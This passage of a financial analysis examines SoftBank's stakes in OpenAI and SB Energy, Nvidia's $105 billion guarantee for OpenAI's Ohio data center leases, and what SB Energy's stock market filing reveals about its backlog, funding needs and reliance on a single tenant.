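| After the October payment | $64.6 billion | $109.6 billion, if nothing else changed | $45 billion |

The September figures come from *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (Singh, 2026), and the last valuation is a projection. It is about 13% of $852 billion, OpenAI's valuation including the whole $122 billion funding round. SoftBank therefore seems to value its shares at the price of that round. It supplied a quarter of the money and other investors supplied the remaining $92 billion, so the price isn't just SoftBank's own opinion.

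### Two sets of accounting rules

SoftBank consolidates SB Energy, which means it adds SB Energy's assets, debts, revenue and costs to its own as if they were a single company. Payments between the two then cancel out. In August 2025, for example, SoftBank Group eliminated from its group accounts the cash it had paid into a new holding company for its robotics investments. Its $500 million for SB Energy likewise only moved cash from one part of the group to another. OpenAI's $500 million came from outside, so it added to the group's cash.

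SoftBank owns a minority stake in OpenAI and records it at fair value, an estimate of what the shares would sell for. It updates the estimate every quarter and reports any change as a gain or loss, even if it has sold no shares.

| | SB Energy | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank's position | controlling shareholder | about 13% |
| Money SoftBank puts in | cancels out in the group accounts | becomes an investment at fair value |
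| If the company's value rises | no gain in SoftBank's profit | SoftBank reports a profit |

OpenAI's valuation has greatly affected SoftBank's profit. Between January and March 2026, SoftBank recorded a ¥3.9 trillion gain on OpenAI, more than twice its net profit of ¥1.83 trillion ($11.6 billion). Without that gain, it would probably have reported a loss. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Profit Jumps After Emboldened Son Bets More on OpenAI* (2026) described a growing reliance on one startup. From July to September, when the cumulative gain on OpenAI stayed at about $45 billion, SoftBank reported a $7 billion net loss.

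A higher value for SB Energy reduces SoftBank's profit at first. SoftBank's accounts include SB Energy's warrants, and their rise in value produced a loss of ¥453.4 billion ($2.8 billion) between April and June. SB Energy's overheads also rose by ¥183.6 billion, mainly because the shares it gives its staff had become more valuable. SoftBank valued the warrants at about $6.5 billion at the end of June, $1 billion more than SB Energy's estimate for OpenAI's warrants. The two companies may have used different accounting standards or valued SB Energy differently.

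SoftBank still has good reason to want a higher valuation. In its 2026 annual report, SoftBank Group calls net asset value its most important measure. This is the value of everything SoftBank owns minus its net debt, with listed subsidiaries counted at their share price. SoftBank owns about 90% of the chip designer Arm. Between March and June 2026, a rise in Arm's share price added ¥30 trillion to SoftBank's net asset value and nothing to its profit.

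SoftBank generally counts unlisted subsidiaries only at their balance-sheet value. If SB Energy listed at a valuation of $50 billion and SoftBank owned 60% of it, for example, SoftBank could count its stake at $30 billion. It could also borrow against the shares, as it does with its Arm shares.

### How one lease can raise both values

Suppose an investor owns 80% of a landlord and 10% of a tenant, and the two sign a lease on a building that will cost $1,000 to construct. The rent is worth $1,300 in today's money. The tenant expects to earn $1,800 from the building after all its costs except rent.

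| | Landlord | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected income | 1,300 in rent | 1,800 from customers |
| Cost | 1,000 for construction | 1,300 in rent |
| Rise in the company's value | 300 | 500 |
| Investor's share | 240 | 50 |
| Where the investor reports it | net asset value, once the landlord is listed | profit |

The investor is $290 richer on paper before construction starts, but its gains on both the landlord and the tenant depend on what the tenant's customers pay. If they pay only $900, the tenant's revenue from the building won't cover its rent, and the landlord's gain is also in doubt.

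The investor also benefits from a higher rent. If the rent were worth $100 more, the investor would gain $80 through the landlord and lose $10 through the tenant. SoftBank is in a similar position because it owns a much larger share of SB Energy than of OpenAI. OpenAI's other shareholders benefit from a lower rent, though the warrants return some of the landlord's gain to them.

SoftBank's gain on OpenAI did not change between July and September 2026, even though OpenAI signed the Ohio leases in August. But SoftBank appears to revalue OpenAI at funding rounds, so any effect of the leases may not show up until the next one.

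### Where the money came from

SoftBank raised some of the money by selling other technology shares. In October 2025 it sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.83 billion and planned to put part of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Adnkronos' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). It also sold shares in the phone company T-Mobile. These sales covered only a small part of what it had promised OpenAI, so it borrowed most of the rest.

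In March 2026 more than 30 financial institutions agreed to provide a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower plans to replace with longer-term money. The loan expires in March 2027.

| 2026 bridge loan | Amount |
|---|---|
| Borrowed, April to June | $20 billion |
| Repaid, April to June | $3.6 billion |
| Owed at the end of June | $16.4 billion |
| Borrowed in July | $10 billion |
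| Not yet borrowed in early August | $10 billion |

SoftBank paid OpenAI only $10 billion between April and June, half of what it drew from the bridge loan. In the same quarter it repaid $12 billion of older bridge loans, which had financed its investment in OpenAI and its purchase of the chip company Ampere, so some of the new debt probably replaced old debt.

SoftBank tried to replace the bridge loan by borrowing $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. Talks stalled because banks found it difficult to value a private company, according to The Star's *SoftBank books lower Q1 profit, gain on Intel stake* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* that SoftBank then offered a corporate guarantee. The guarantee meant the banks did not have to rely on OpenAI's valuation alone.

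SoftBank signed the loan in August. The Star describes the OpenAI stake as the collateral, but Singh explains that the shares are not formally pledged. The stated collateral is the borrower's cash account. If the OpenAI shares lose enough value, SoftBank must add cash or repay the loan. In September, Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026) reported that about 20 banks had committed to an enlarged two-year loan of $11.87 billion. This was probably the same loan, although Singh still put it at $10 billion in November.

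SoftBank planned to fund the October payment by selling $10 billion and €1 billion of bonds, according to Huxiu's *孙正义又去借钱了，百亿美元继续押注OpenAI* (2026). The money was to arrive on September 29 and go to OpenAI on October 1. Huxiu takes the two-day gap as a sign that cash was tight. The timing may also have been ordinary planning, since borrowing earlier would have meant paying interest on idle money, and SoftBank still had $10 billion available from the bridge loan in August.

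Interest is a more serious burden. SoftBank's own interest bill was ¥265.8 billion ($1.7 billion) from April to June, about twice as much as a year earlier. It has to pay this in cash, but its gain on OpenAI exists only on paper until it sells shares. Listing OpenAI on the stock market would make selling easier, but Huxiu reports that Altman thinks the timing is wrong.

### What the rating agencies said

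S&P changed its outlook on SoftBank from stable to negative in March 2026. It expected the quality of SoftBank's assets and its financial flexibility to weaken, according to Parameter. A chart in SoftBank's August briefing appears to show that S&P restored the stable outlook on July 16. S&P rated SoftBank BB+, one step below investment grade. The Japanese agency JCR rated it A, five steps higher, but with a negative outlook.

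SoftBank judges its borrowing by its loan-to-value ratio, which is net debt divided by the value of its holdings. Its policy is to keep the ratio below 25% in normal times and 35% in an emergency. The ratio fell from 17% in March to 13% in June only because Arm's share price rose so quickly. Huxiu points out that net debt rose over the same period, from ¥8.2 trillion to ¥10.8 trillion.

In calculating the ratio, SoftBank also excludes loans secured on its shares in Arm and other listed companies, and deducts the same amount from the value of its holdings. One argument for this is that if SoftBank doesn't repay the Arm loans, the lenders can claim only the shares. Without its adjustments, the June ratio would have been about 18.5%.

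### SoftBank as its own tenant

SoftBank is on both sides of the lease at Cosmos, SB Energy's small data center in Austin's Highpoint Mega Campus, formerly the 3M Park. In May 2026 an SB Energy subsidiary sold $999 million of high-yield notes to pay for the data center. High-yield notes are bonds rated below investment grade, which pay more interest because the risk of default is higher. These notes are also secured, so their holders have a claim on assets if the borrower fails to pay. Milbank described the sale as SB Energy's first high-yield offering and its largest project financing so far.

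Milbank and Renaissance Capital are almost certainly describing the same project. Milbank doesn't name Cosmos or the tenant, while Renaissance Capital's profile names SoftBank as the customer at Cosmos but doesn't mention the notes. However, SB Energy has only one contracted campus in Austin, and the capacities fit. Its filing counts 0.8 GW-IT under construction, and Milam County's 753 megawatts plus Austin's 50 make 803.

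The notes raised about $20 million per megawatt, which matches the average cost SB Energy expects across its data centers, so bondholders are probably paying for nearly the whole building. The rent of about $167 million a year should be enough to repay them. At 8% interest, for example, repaying $999 million over 15 years would take about $117 million a year.

Cosmos may not show demand for SB Energy's buildings. SB Energy can count $2.5 billion of rent from a customer, but if SoftBank also consolidates the tenant, that rent cancels out in the group accounts, and SoftBank has in effect borrowed $999 million to build itself a data center.

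SoftBank may well have a use for the building in Austin. In July 2026 it set up SB Neo to expand its neocloud business, which rents out computing power for AI, into the United States. If outside customers rent the computers in Austin, they will ultimately pay for the building. If SoftBank mainly uses the computers for its own projects, it will have to pay from its other income.

### One bet or two?

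Son said the latest investment in OpenAI would speed up its research and advance SoftBank's strategy for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Next Web describes the plan as owning both the "model layer", through OpenAI, and the "physical layer", through SB Energy.

SoftBank has a reasonable business case for funding both. A shortage of data centers could hold back OpenAI's growth, and SoftBank has more than $60 billion at stake in it. Controlling a developer gives SoftBank some influence over how quickly the data centers are built. It also gets a share of the landlord's profit, which would otherwise go entirely to outsiders. Because lenders can finance most of each building, SoftBank can own the landlord for a small fraction of what it paid for its OpenAI shares.

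Owning the physical infrastructure also brings risks. SoftBank lost $3.7 billion between July and September 2026 after changing its plans for buying power equipment. It had reserved far more turbines than it could use, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). The loss was more than twice SoftBank's known investment in SB Energy that year.

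The main objection is that SoftBank has bet on the same company several times. Singh calls OpenAI an "investment, valuation engine, borrowing reference and infrastructure customer" within one strategy. If OpenAI disappoints, SoftBank could report a loss and face a demand for cash from its lenders while its data center business loses its main tenant.

The two holdings carry somewhat different risks, though. OpenAI has to pay its rent before its shareholders receive anything. If OpenAI's valuation halved but it kept paying rent, SoftBank would lose about $55 billion on its OpenAI shares while SB Energy collected the full rent. Both holdings would suffer directly only if OpenAI stopped paying or negotiated a lower rent. SB Energy could then look for other tenants, but demand for AI data centers would probably be weak.

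SoftBank's stake in Arm gives its lenders further protection. The next table starts from SoftBank's net debt in June and share prices on August 5, when Arm's shares were already down almost a quarter from their June level.

| Scenario | Loan-to-value ratio |
|---|---|
| No further change | 16% |
| OpenAI's value halves | 17% |
| Arm's share price halves | 22% |
| Both halve | 26% |

SoftBank would exceed its 25% limit if OpenAI's valuation and Arm's share price both collapsed, but not if only OpenAI's valuation did. The two could easily fall together, because Arm's share price also depends on enthusiasm for AI. The true ratios would be somewhat higher because SoftBank has borrowed more since June.

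By November, SoftBank's shares had fallen by more than half from their June peak. Analysts at Macquarie said the company's broad exposure to AI had made it more sensitive to falling markets, but they still considered its balance sheet resilient. Yoshimitsu Goto, SoftBank's chief financial officer, said this was not the time to invest aggressively. OpenAI may nevertheless need more money. Between 2026 and 2030, it expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in, according to Huxiu, which argues that SoftBank has to keep funding OpenAI to protect its existing investment.

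## What did Nvidia guarantee at the Ohio campus?

Nvidia guaranteed that SB Energy would recover a minimum value from about half of its Ohio campus if OpenAI defaulted on its leases there. Nvidia could have to pay up to $105 billion. OpenAI needed a backer because it expects to spend far more than it earns until 2030 and has no investment-grade credit rating, as State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) points out. Lenders would therefore hesitate to finance a building based on OpenAI's lease alone. In return for the guarantee, the campus will use Nvidia's chips almost exclusively.

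### From one Texas site to Ohio

In January 2026, OpenAI had leased only the Milam County site from SB Energy. On August 17, Nvidia (2026) announced that OpenAI would also lease PORTS-Pike, an 8 GW-IT campus in southern Ohio. The campus includes part of a former plant where the US government enriched uranium during the Cold War. The data centers will be built on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the plant, according to SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, a request for help with federal permits.

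OpenAI signed 17 leases in August, each for 20 years. Pike County (2026) expects up to 17 data center buildings, so each lease presumably covers one building. An average building would provide about 470 megawatts for computers, nearly two-thirds as much as the whole Milam County site.

County officials have proposed exempting each building from property tax for 15 years in exchange for payments of up to $1.5 billion. The maximum is about 1% of what the campus would cost at SB Energy's average of $20 billion per gigawatt. They published these terms for public comment on November 18 and expected construction to begin in 2026. A day later, SB Energy still listed all 8 GW-IT as contracted but not under construction, according to Quartr.

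OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely using the existing grid of AEP Ohio, the local utility. Later capacity needs new power plants and transmission lines. In March the Department of Energy projected four years of construction, but OpenAI now expects six, ending in 2032, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*. OpenAI pays rent only on finished capacity, so delays would cost SB Energy income.

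Most of the electricity is due to come from 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation that SB Energy will not own. SiliconANGLE puts the cost of the power plant at $33 billion. The Next Web reports that the US government owns the plant and Japan is financing it under a trade deal. This could be true if the SoftBank affiliate is developing the plant for the government. But the plant had no financing when SB Energy filed its prospectus, so Japanese financing was at most planned at that time.

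### What would make Nvidia pay

Nvidia disclosed the guarantee in a notice to the SEC on August 17 and gave more detail in its next quarterly report. The guarantee covers about 4.25 GW-IT in nine phases. That is almost exactly the capacity of nine average buildings, so Nvidia seems to have guaranteed nine of the 17 and taken an option on the other eight. For each building, a payment would come about as follows:

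1. SB Energy finishes the building and OpenAI's lease starts. Only then does Nvidia's guarantee of that building take effect.
2. OpenAI fails to make payments under the lease, or becomes insolvent and defaults.
3. Nvidia chooses a remedy. It can take over the lease, make SB Energy look for a new tenant, start a sale, let the lease end, or wait up to a year while covering some of the project's costs.
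4. If a new lease or a sale brings in less than the guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia pays the difference.
5. OpenAI then owes Nvidia whatever Nvidia has paid.

The minimum value consists of data center, power and transmission costs, according to The Energy Mag's summary of the contract, *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data*. Nvidia did not give the amounts in its August notice. Suppose the minimum for one building is $10 billion and a lease at OpenAI's rent would be worth the same.

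| After OpenAI defaults | SB Energy recovers | Nvidia pays | If the same happened at all nine buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new tenant pays the same rent | $10 billion | nothing | nothing |
| A new tenant pays 30% less | $7 billion | $3 billion | $27 billion |
| No tenant appears and a buyer pays $2 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion | $72 billion |

The cap applies to Nvidia's "aggregate payment obligation", according to the notice quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *UAO daily brief* (2026). It therefore seems to limit what Nvidia pays after SB Energy has recovered what it can. If the shortfalls came to $110 billion, SB Energy and its lenders would bear the last $5 billion.

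The guarantee grows as buildings open and shrinks over each lease, so Nvidia would not owe the full amount at first. The next table assumes that three buildings open at the end of each year from 2028 to 2030, each building accounts for a ninth of the $105 billion, and each share falls evenly over 20 years.

| End of year | Most that Nvidia could owe |
|---|---|
| 2028 | $35 billion |
| 2029 | $68 billion |
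| 2030 | $100 billion |
| 2035 | $74 billion |
| 2040 | $47 billion |
| 2045 | $21 billion |
| 2050 | nothing |

The real amounts may fall more slowly at first, as the balance of a mortgage does.

The guarantee also ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating or ends a lease in a way the lease allows. If OpenAI obtained the rating, SB Energy's lenders would depend on OpenAI alone for the remaining years, and Nvidia does not mention reinstating the guarantee if OpenAI later lost that rating. If OpenAI ended a lease, SB Energy would have neither a tenant nor a guarantor for the building, so its risk depends heavily on when the lease allows OpenAI to leave.

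The guarantee also doesn't protect anyone during construction. If OpenAI became insolvent in 2027, before any of the Ohio leases had started, Nvidia would owe nothing under it. Lenders will have to judge that risk separately. Rooprai and Bautzer reported in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* that the financing was still undecided in August, and that their sources expected a mix of equity, project loans and possibly bonds.

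### Does it cover the rent or the buildings?

Press accounts disagree about what Nvidia is backing. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* describes a guarantee of "conditional lease and power payment obligations". The Next Web argues that Nvidia is backing the value of the buildings rather than what OpenAI owes, and compares the arrangement to a car lease.

Nvidia (2026) describes its obligation in the quarterly report as "limited to defined portions of lease and power payments", while the contracts are called residual value guaranties. Both descriptions are partly right, because missed rent can trigger the guarantee, but the amount Nvidia owes is a minimum value minus whatever SB Energy recovers from others, rather than OpenAI's monthly bills.

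Nvidia's guarantee differs in one respect from a guarantee of a leased car's residual value. The car's guarantor usually has to pay if the car is worth too little when the lease ends, but Nvidia's guarantee of the building expires at that point. If OpenAI had paid its rent for 20 years, Nvidia would owe nothing, even if the building had lost most of its value.

In practice, then, Nvidia has mainly insured SB Energy against a default by OpenAI, and the building's value determines how much that default would cost. The credit rating clause supports this reading, because a better rating for OpenAI would mean a default was less likely but would not raise the building's resale value.

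### How large is $105 billion?

The cap is higher than the likely cost of the nine buildings. At SB Energy's average cost, 4.25 GW-IT of data centers would cost about $84 billion. A proportional share of the gas plant and the $4.2 billion of planned transmission lines would add roughly $20 billion, bringing the total to about $104 billion, which matches the cap. The match may be a coincidence, but it fits The Energy Mag's description of the minimum value.

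Nvidia stresses that it has not guaranteed the full cost of the site. That is certainly true if the cost includes the chips and servers, which are more expensive than the buildings. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) cites Nvidia's estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion for each gigawatt of complete AI infrastructure. At that rate, the guaranteed half of the campus would cost $213 billion to $255 billion, and the cap on Nvidia's guarantee would be 41% to 49% of that cost.

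The cap also equals about ten years of rent on the nine buildings. OpenAI would pay roughly $10 billion a year for them at the average rate implied by SB Energy's backlog.

Nvidia had previously guaranteed $3.5 billion of data center leases for smaller cloud companies. The Ohio guarantee raises the total to $108.5 billion and makes up 97% of it. Less than a week before the announcement, Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley had told clients that Nvidia's direct credit exposure was "mostly confined" to backstops for "a couple of smaller neoclouds", according to State of AI. *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* (Burke, 2026) puts Nvidia's annual free cash flow at more than $100 billion, which is close to the guarantee's cap, so Nvidia could probably survive the worst case. But its cash flow would also suffer if its largest customers were in trouble.

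### What Nvidia gets in return

Nvidia wrote in its quarterly report that the campus would exclusively host its AI infrastructure "in exchange for the guarantees", subject to limited exceptions that it did not list. It had taken warrants in return for some of its earlier guarantees.

Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, sees the guarantee as a way for Nvidia to secure exclusivity. OpenAI had agreed to use 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and about 10 gigawatts of custom chips it is designing with Broadcom. Both suppliers have now largely lost the chance to sell chips for OpenAI's biggest planned campus. Burke argues that a rival would need to offer not only good chips but also comparable credit, which AMD and Broadcom had not offered on this scale.

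Burke takes the exclusivity to cover all 8 GW-IT, whereas The Next Web limits it to the first half of the campus. Nvidia's announcement is broad enough to allow Burke's reading, but the company's sales projections favour The Next Web's. *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, an essay by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, counts about 12 gigawatts of existing and planned OpenAI commitments, rising to about 16 only if Nvidia extends its support to the rest of the Ohio campus. If Nvidia were already certain of supplying the second half, it would have no reason to leave those gigawatts out of the 12-gigawatt figure.

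Nvidia alone can decide whether to extend the guarantee to the other eight buildings. If it declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor, SiliconANGLE reports. That gives OpenAI a reason to keep Nvidia interested, but a competitor such as AMD could also offer to guarantee those buildings in exchange for putting its own chips there.

Huang estimates that each generation of systems in the first half of the campus would contain about 1.5 million Nvidia processors and bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. That revenue would be 1.4 to 1.9 times the cap. Burke calculated a higher ratio, two to five times, because he estimated the guarantee at $42 billion to $85 billion.

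Both ratios overstate what the guarantee is worth to Nvidia, because they count revenue rather than profit and because OpenAI would probably have bought many of the same chips for another site. But OpenAI has to equip each building before using it, so Nvidia should make its first sales near the start of each lease, when OpenAI is least likely to have defaulted. Unless Nvidia also lends OpenAI the money for the chips, it would keep that revenue even if it had to pay on the guarantee years later.

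If each generation of chips lasted five years, OpenAI would spend $30 billion to $40 billion a year on Nvidia's systems in the nine buildings, three to four times the rent. Nvidia's support for the rent makes that spending possible.

### The $3 billion of shares

Nvidia has also committed $3 billion to SB Energy's shares, in two equal parts. Its August announcement mentioned only the first $1.5 billion.

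| | Prepaid forward | Private placement |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| What happens | Nvidia pays first and receives shares later | Nvidia buys shares directly from SB Energy when it lists |
| Price | apparently 10% below the listing price | the listing price |

SentiSense dates the forward to August 17, the day Nvidia announced the guarantee. TechRepublic reports the discount but doesn't specify which of the two transactions it applies to. It is presumably the forward, because SentiSense reports that Nvidia will pay the full listing price in the private placement. A 10% discount would give Nvidia about $1.67 billion of shares for $1.5 billion, a modest gain of $167 million for paying early and accepting the risk that the listing is delayed or fails.

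Nvidia would own about 6% of SB Energy at a valuation of $50 billion. The shares in the private placement carry no votes, so Nvidia would share in any profit but have no say in how SoftBank runs the company. SB Energy can spend the $3 billion on general corporate purposes and does not have to use it in Ohio.

The $3 billion investment is small compared with the guarantee, but SB Energy would be certain to receive it once the listing closes, while the guarantee may never pay out. The investment is also about three times SB Energy's unrestricted cash in September, so the delay to the listing matters to SB Energy as well as to OpenAI.

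### From $250 billion to $105 billion

Investors first heard of a much larger guarantee. On July 27, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) described reported talks about backing the whole Ohio campus and providing another $350 billion of financing for chips. Hong reports that Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day and attributes the fall to worries about circular financing. The Next Web reports a 5% fall and adds that the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default reached a record that month. Because the reports combined the guarantee with the chip financing, the fall doesn't show how investors would have reacted to the guarantee alone.

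By August 14 the reported figure was below $120 billion. Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, describes the change as a reduction in Nvidia's initial commitment, and "initial" is an important qualification. Most of the reduction came from covering fewer buildings:

- July's figure was $250 billion for 8 GW-IT, or about $31 billion per gigawatt.
- At that rate, 4.25 GW-IT would have required a guarantee of about $133 billion.
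- The final cap is $105 billion, or about $25 billion per gigawatt.

About $117 billion of the $145 billion reduction therefore comes from the smaller area, and only $28 billion from better terms for Nvidia. If Nvidia used its option on the same terms, its total commitment would rise to about $198 billion.

Nvidia's shares were near a record high on the day it announced the final figure. State of AI suggests that the earlier report had made $105 billion look small, even though Nvidia's first such guarantee, less than a year before, was capped at $860 million. Investors also had better reasons for relief, since they now knew that the guarantee excluded unfinished buildings and that Nvidia would cover only what a new tenant or buyer didn't pay. Danni Hewson of the investment platform AJ Bell told Reuters that investors were right to worry about a "never-ending loop of AI deals", but that some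 circular financing was inevitable with so few companies in the field.

### "No. OpenAI will pay the lease"

In his essay, Huang denies that the arrangement is circular financing, writing, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." He is right about the rent. Under the guarantee, Nvidia doesn't give OpenAI money to pay SB Energy, and Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults. The arrangement isn't round-tripping either, because OpenAI will get buildings it intends to use and Nvidia has disclosed the main terms.

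But State of AI argues that what matters is whose credit makes the lease financeable, not just who pays the rent. Huang's explanation suggests that it is Nvidia's. He writes that leading AI companies are growing faster than "their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". Nvidia backs one of these companies with its own credit and receives the exclusive right to sell it chips at the site, which makes the deal vendor financing through a guarantee instead of a loan.

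Whether the arrangement is also circular depends on Nvidia's investments in OpenAI and SB Energy. Nvidia is an investor in OpenAI, so some of the money OpenAI spends on rent and chips may have come from Nvidia. Nvidia is also buying shares in SB Energy, whose value depends on leases that Nvidia's guarantee helps to finance. The guarantee could therefore raise the value of those shares as well as Nvidia's sales. In his answer, Huang addressed the lease but neither investment.

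He also compares the guarantee to the way Nvidia secures scarce components from its suppliers. Nvidia had $279 billion of such supply commitments in July 2026, more than twice the guarantee. The comparison is fair in that a shortage of powered buildings can limit chip sales, as a shortage of memory can. But Nvidia buys memory to put in its own products, while in Ohio it is supporting a customer's purchase, and its loss would depend on whether that customer can pay.

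OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia offers limited protection. State of AI argues that OpenAI would owe the money only after failing to pay its rent, when it would be least able to repay anyone. That overstates the problem, because a company that misses payments can still have value, and Nvidia might recover part of its money in a restructuring. The promise also discourages OpenAI from abandoning a building that it can afford but no longer wants. If OpenAI collapsed, though, Nvidia would be one of many creditors.

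Nvidia's better protection is the chance of finding another tenant. Huang argues that many companies use its chips and the same software runs on them everywhere, so a cloud provider or another AI company could take over the capacity. This is plausible if OpenAI fails for reasons of its own, such as losing customers to a competitor that then needs more computing power, but much less plausible if it fails because demand for AI is weak, since other potential tenants would be cutting back too. The guarantee would therefore cost Nvidia most under the same conditions that hurt its chip sales. State of AI adds that no one has had to re-let an AI campus of several gigawatts, so neither Nvidia nor SB Energy's lenders have a precedent for the price.

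## What does SB Energy's filing for a stock market listing show?

SB Energy's filing shows a small solar power company with contracts to become a very large data center landlord. In the first nine months of 2026, it had $177.1 million of revenue, nearly all from electricity, and no data center in operation. Its backlog was $439 billion, about 2,000 times its 2025 revenue. It expects to spend about $176 billion to earn that money and has yet to raise most of it.

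SB Energy published its prospectus on September 1, 2026, and amended it on September 21 and November 19. When it announced the filing, the company noted that it can't sell any shares until its registration with the SEC takes effect.

### The business today

SB Energy divides its business into data centers, power, and a services arm that designs, builds and runs projects. The services arm works for SB Energy's own projects, according to Renaissance Capital's *SoftBank-backed power infrastructure developer SB Energy files for an estimated $5 billion* (2026), so it brings in little outside revenue. The data centers have earned nothing yet, so most of the company's revenue comes from its solar farms and batteries.

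In September SB Energy could point to revenue growth of 66.4% in the first half of the year. The November figures look much weaker. Subtracting the half-year revenue from the nine-month revenue in Quartr's summary gives the third quarter:

| Revenue | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | $83 million | $139 million | +66% |
| July to September | $81 million | $38 million | −52% |
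| Nine months | $164 million | $177 million | +8% |

Solar farms normally do well in summer, so the season doesn't explain why revenue halved. SB Energy may count changes in the value of its power contracts as revenue, as some electricity producers do, which can raise revenue in one quarter and lower it in another. It may also have sold a project or had one out of service. Whatever the cause, revenue in the first half was a poor guide to revenue for the year. Revenue had also fallen in 2025, from $232.2 million to $213.5 million.

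SB Energy made a profit of $106.1 million in 2024 and lost $738 million in 2025. Part of the loss probably came from the cost of entering the data center business in 2025. OpenAI's warrants did not contribute to the loss, because SB Energy issued them only in January 2026.

SB Energy owed $4.6 billion at the end of September, of which $1.2 billion was due within a year. It had just under $1 billion of unrestricted cash and $1.16 billion of restricted cash, which it can use only for particular purposes. It plans to repay about $473 million of loans by drawing on a new credit facility, and would keep the proceeds of the listing for construction and running costs.

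### What the backlog promises

A landlord's backlog is mostly the total rent due over the full terms of its signed leases. Data centers account for $430 billion of SB Energy's $439 billion backlog. The other $9 billion presumably comes mainly from electricity contracts. That $9 billion is 42 times SB Energy's 2025 revenue, so it must include revenue from power projects that the company hasn't finished. Finishing them would raise its solar and storage capacity from about 2.2 gigawatts to 5.5.

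The backlog is firmer than a sales forecast because OpenAI has signed leases. But OpenAI owes rent only on buildings that SB Energy completes, and SB Energy has never completed one of this kind. Axios (2026) described the company as having "little operational data center experience". SB Energy wrote in its prospectus, as quoted by Latitude Media, that there was "no assurance" it would finish its projects on time "or at all". It listed slow deliveries of power equipment and growing local opposition to data centers among the obstacles.

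Backlog is also revenue rather than profit. SB Energy has to pay for the buildings, and the interest on anything it borrows, out of the $430 billion. A dollar of rent due in 2045 also adds as much to the total as a dollar due in 2027, even though later payments are worth less today. At an interest rate of 8%, $100 due in 2040 is worth about $34 today.

### When the rent is due

The companies' target dates, from late 2026 for Austin to 2032 for the last Ohio buildings, allow a rough schedule of the rent. It also needs a few assumptions:

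- Austin pays rent from the start of 2027, half of Milam County from 2028 and the rest from 2029.
- The first 800 megawatts in Ohio open at the end of 2028, and the other 7.2 gigawatts in four equal steps, one at the end of each year until 2032.
- OpenAI pays about $2.4 million per megawatt a year, the average that the backlog implies.

| Year | Capacity paying rent | Rent for the year | Share of the $430 billion received so far |
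|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.05 GW-IT | $0.2 billion | under 0.1% |
| 2028 | 0.4 GW-IT | $1.1 billion | 0.3% |
| 2029 | 1.6 GW-IT | $4.0 billion | 1% |
| 2030 | 3.4 GW-IT | $8.4 billion | 3% |
| 2031 | 5.2 GW-IT | $12.8 billion | 6% |
| 2032 | 7.0 GW-IT | $17.1 billion | 10% |
| 2033 | 8.8 GW-IT | $21.5 billion | 15% |

On this schedule, about 97% of the rent is more than four years away. SB Energy would not collect half of the total until around the end of 2040. 金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026) cites a Reuters Breakingviews estimate that only about a tenth of the contract revenue is due within six years, which agrees with the figure for 2032.

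Delays would matter a great deal in the early years. SB Energy would collect about $43 billion by the end of 2032 if the buildings opened on schedule, but only about $28 billion if every Ohio building opened a year late. Many of its costs, such as interest, would continue despite the delay.

### The $176 billion

SB Energy expects to spend the $176 billion over roughly six years, an average of about $29 billion a year. Data centers account for $173 billion of the total. If the spending ended in 2032, SB Energy would by then have spent about $4 on data centers for every $1 of rent received.

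SB Energy reportedly hopes to raise $5 billion to $7 billion from the listing, which is 3% to 4% of the total. Nvidia's separate share purchases would bring the new money to between $8 billion and $10 billion, or about 5%. Lenders would have to provide most of the rest, unless SB Energy sold more shares later or found partners to own part of each building.

SB Energy said in its draft prospectus that its ability to finance the Ohio campus relied heavily on Nvidia's guarantee, according to 李. Lenders would still bear the risks that the guarantee doesn't cover, such as construction.

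Lenders also had reason to be careful about OpenAI's other landlords. The $18 billion loan for Oracle's Project Jupiter, a planned 4.5-gigawatt Stargate site in New Mexico, was trading at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar in September, according to 卜 in *全球最大数据中心融资遇阻！ 软银旗下SB Energy IPO延期，500亿美元估值遭质疑*. Residents objected to the site's effects on water and air, and the state land office had refused permission for a gas pipeline. SB Energy's Ohio campus also depends on new gas generation, so similar problems could raise its borrowing costs.

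### One tenant

OpenAI has leased 8,753 of SB Energy's 8,803 contracted megawatts, or 99.4%.

| Site | Tenant | Power for computers | Share | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos, Austin | SoftBank | 50 MW | 0.6% | under construction |
| Milam County | OpenAI | 753 MW | 8.6% | under construction |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | OpenAI | 8,000 MW | 90.9% | construction not started |

SB Energy therefore has no data center customer that is independent of both SoftBank and OpenAI.

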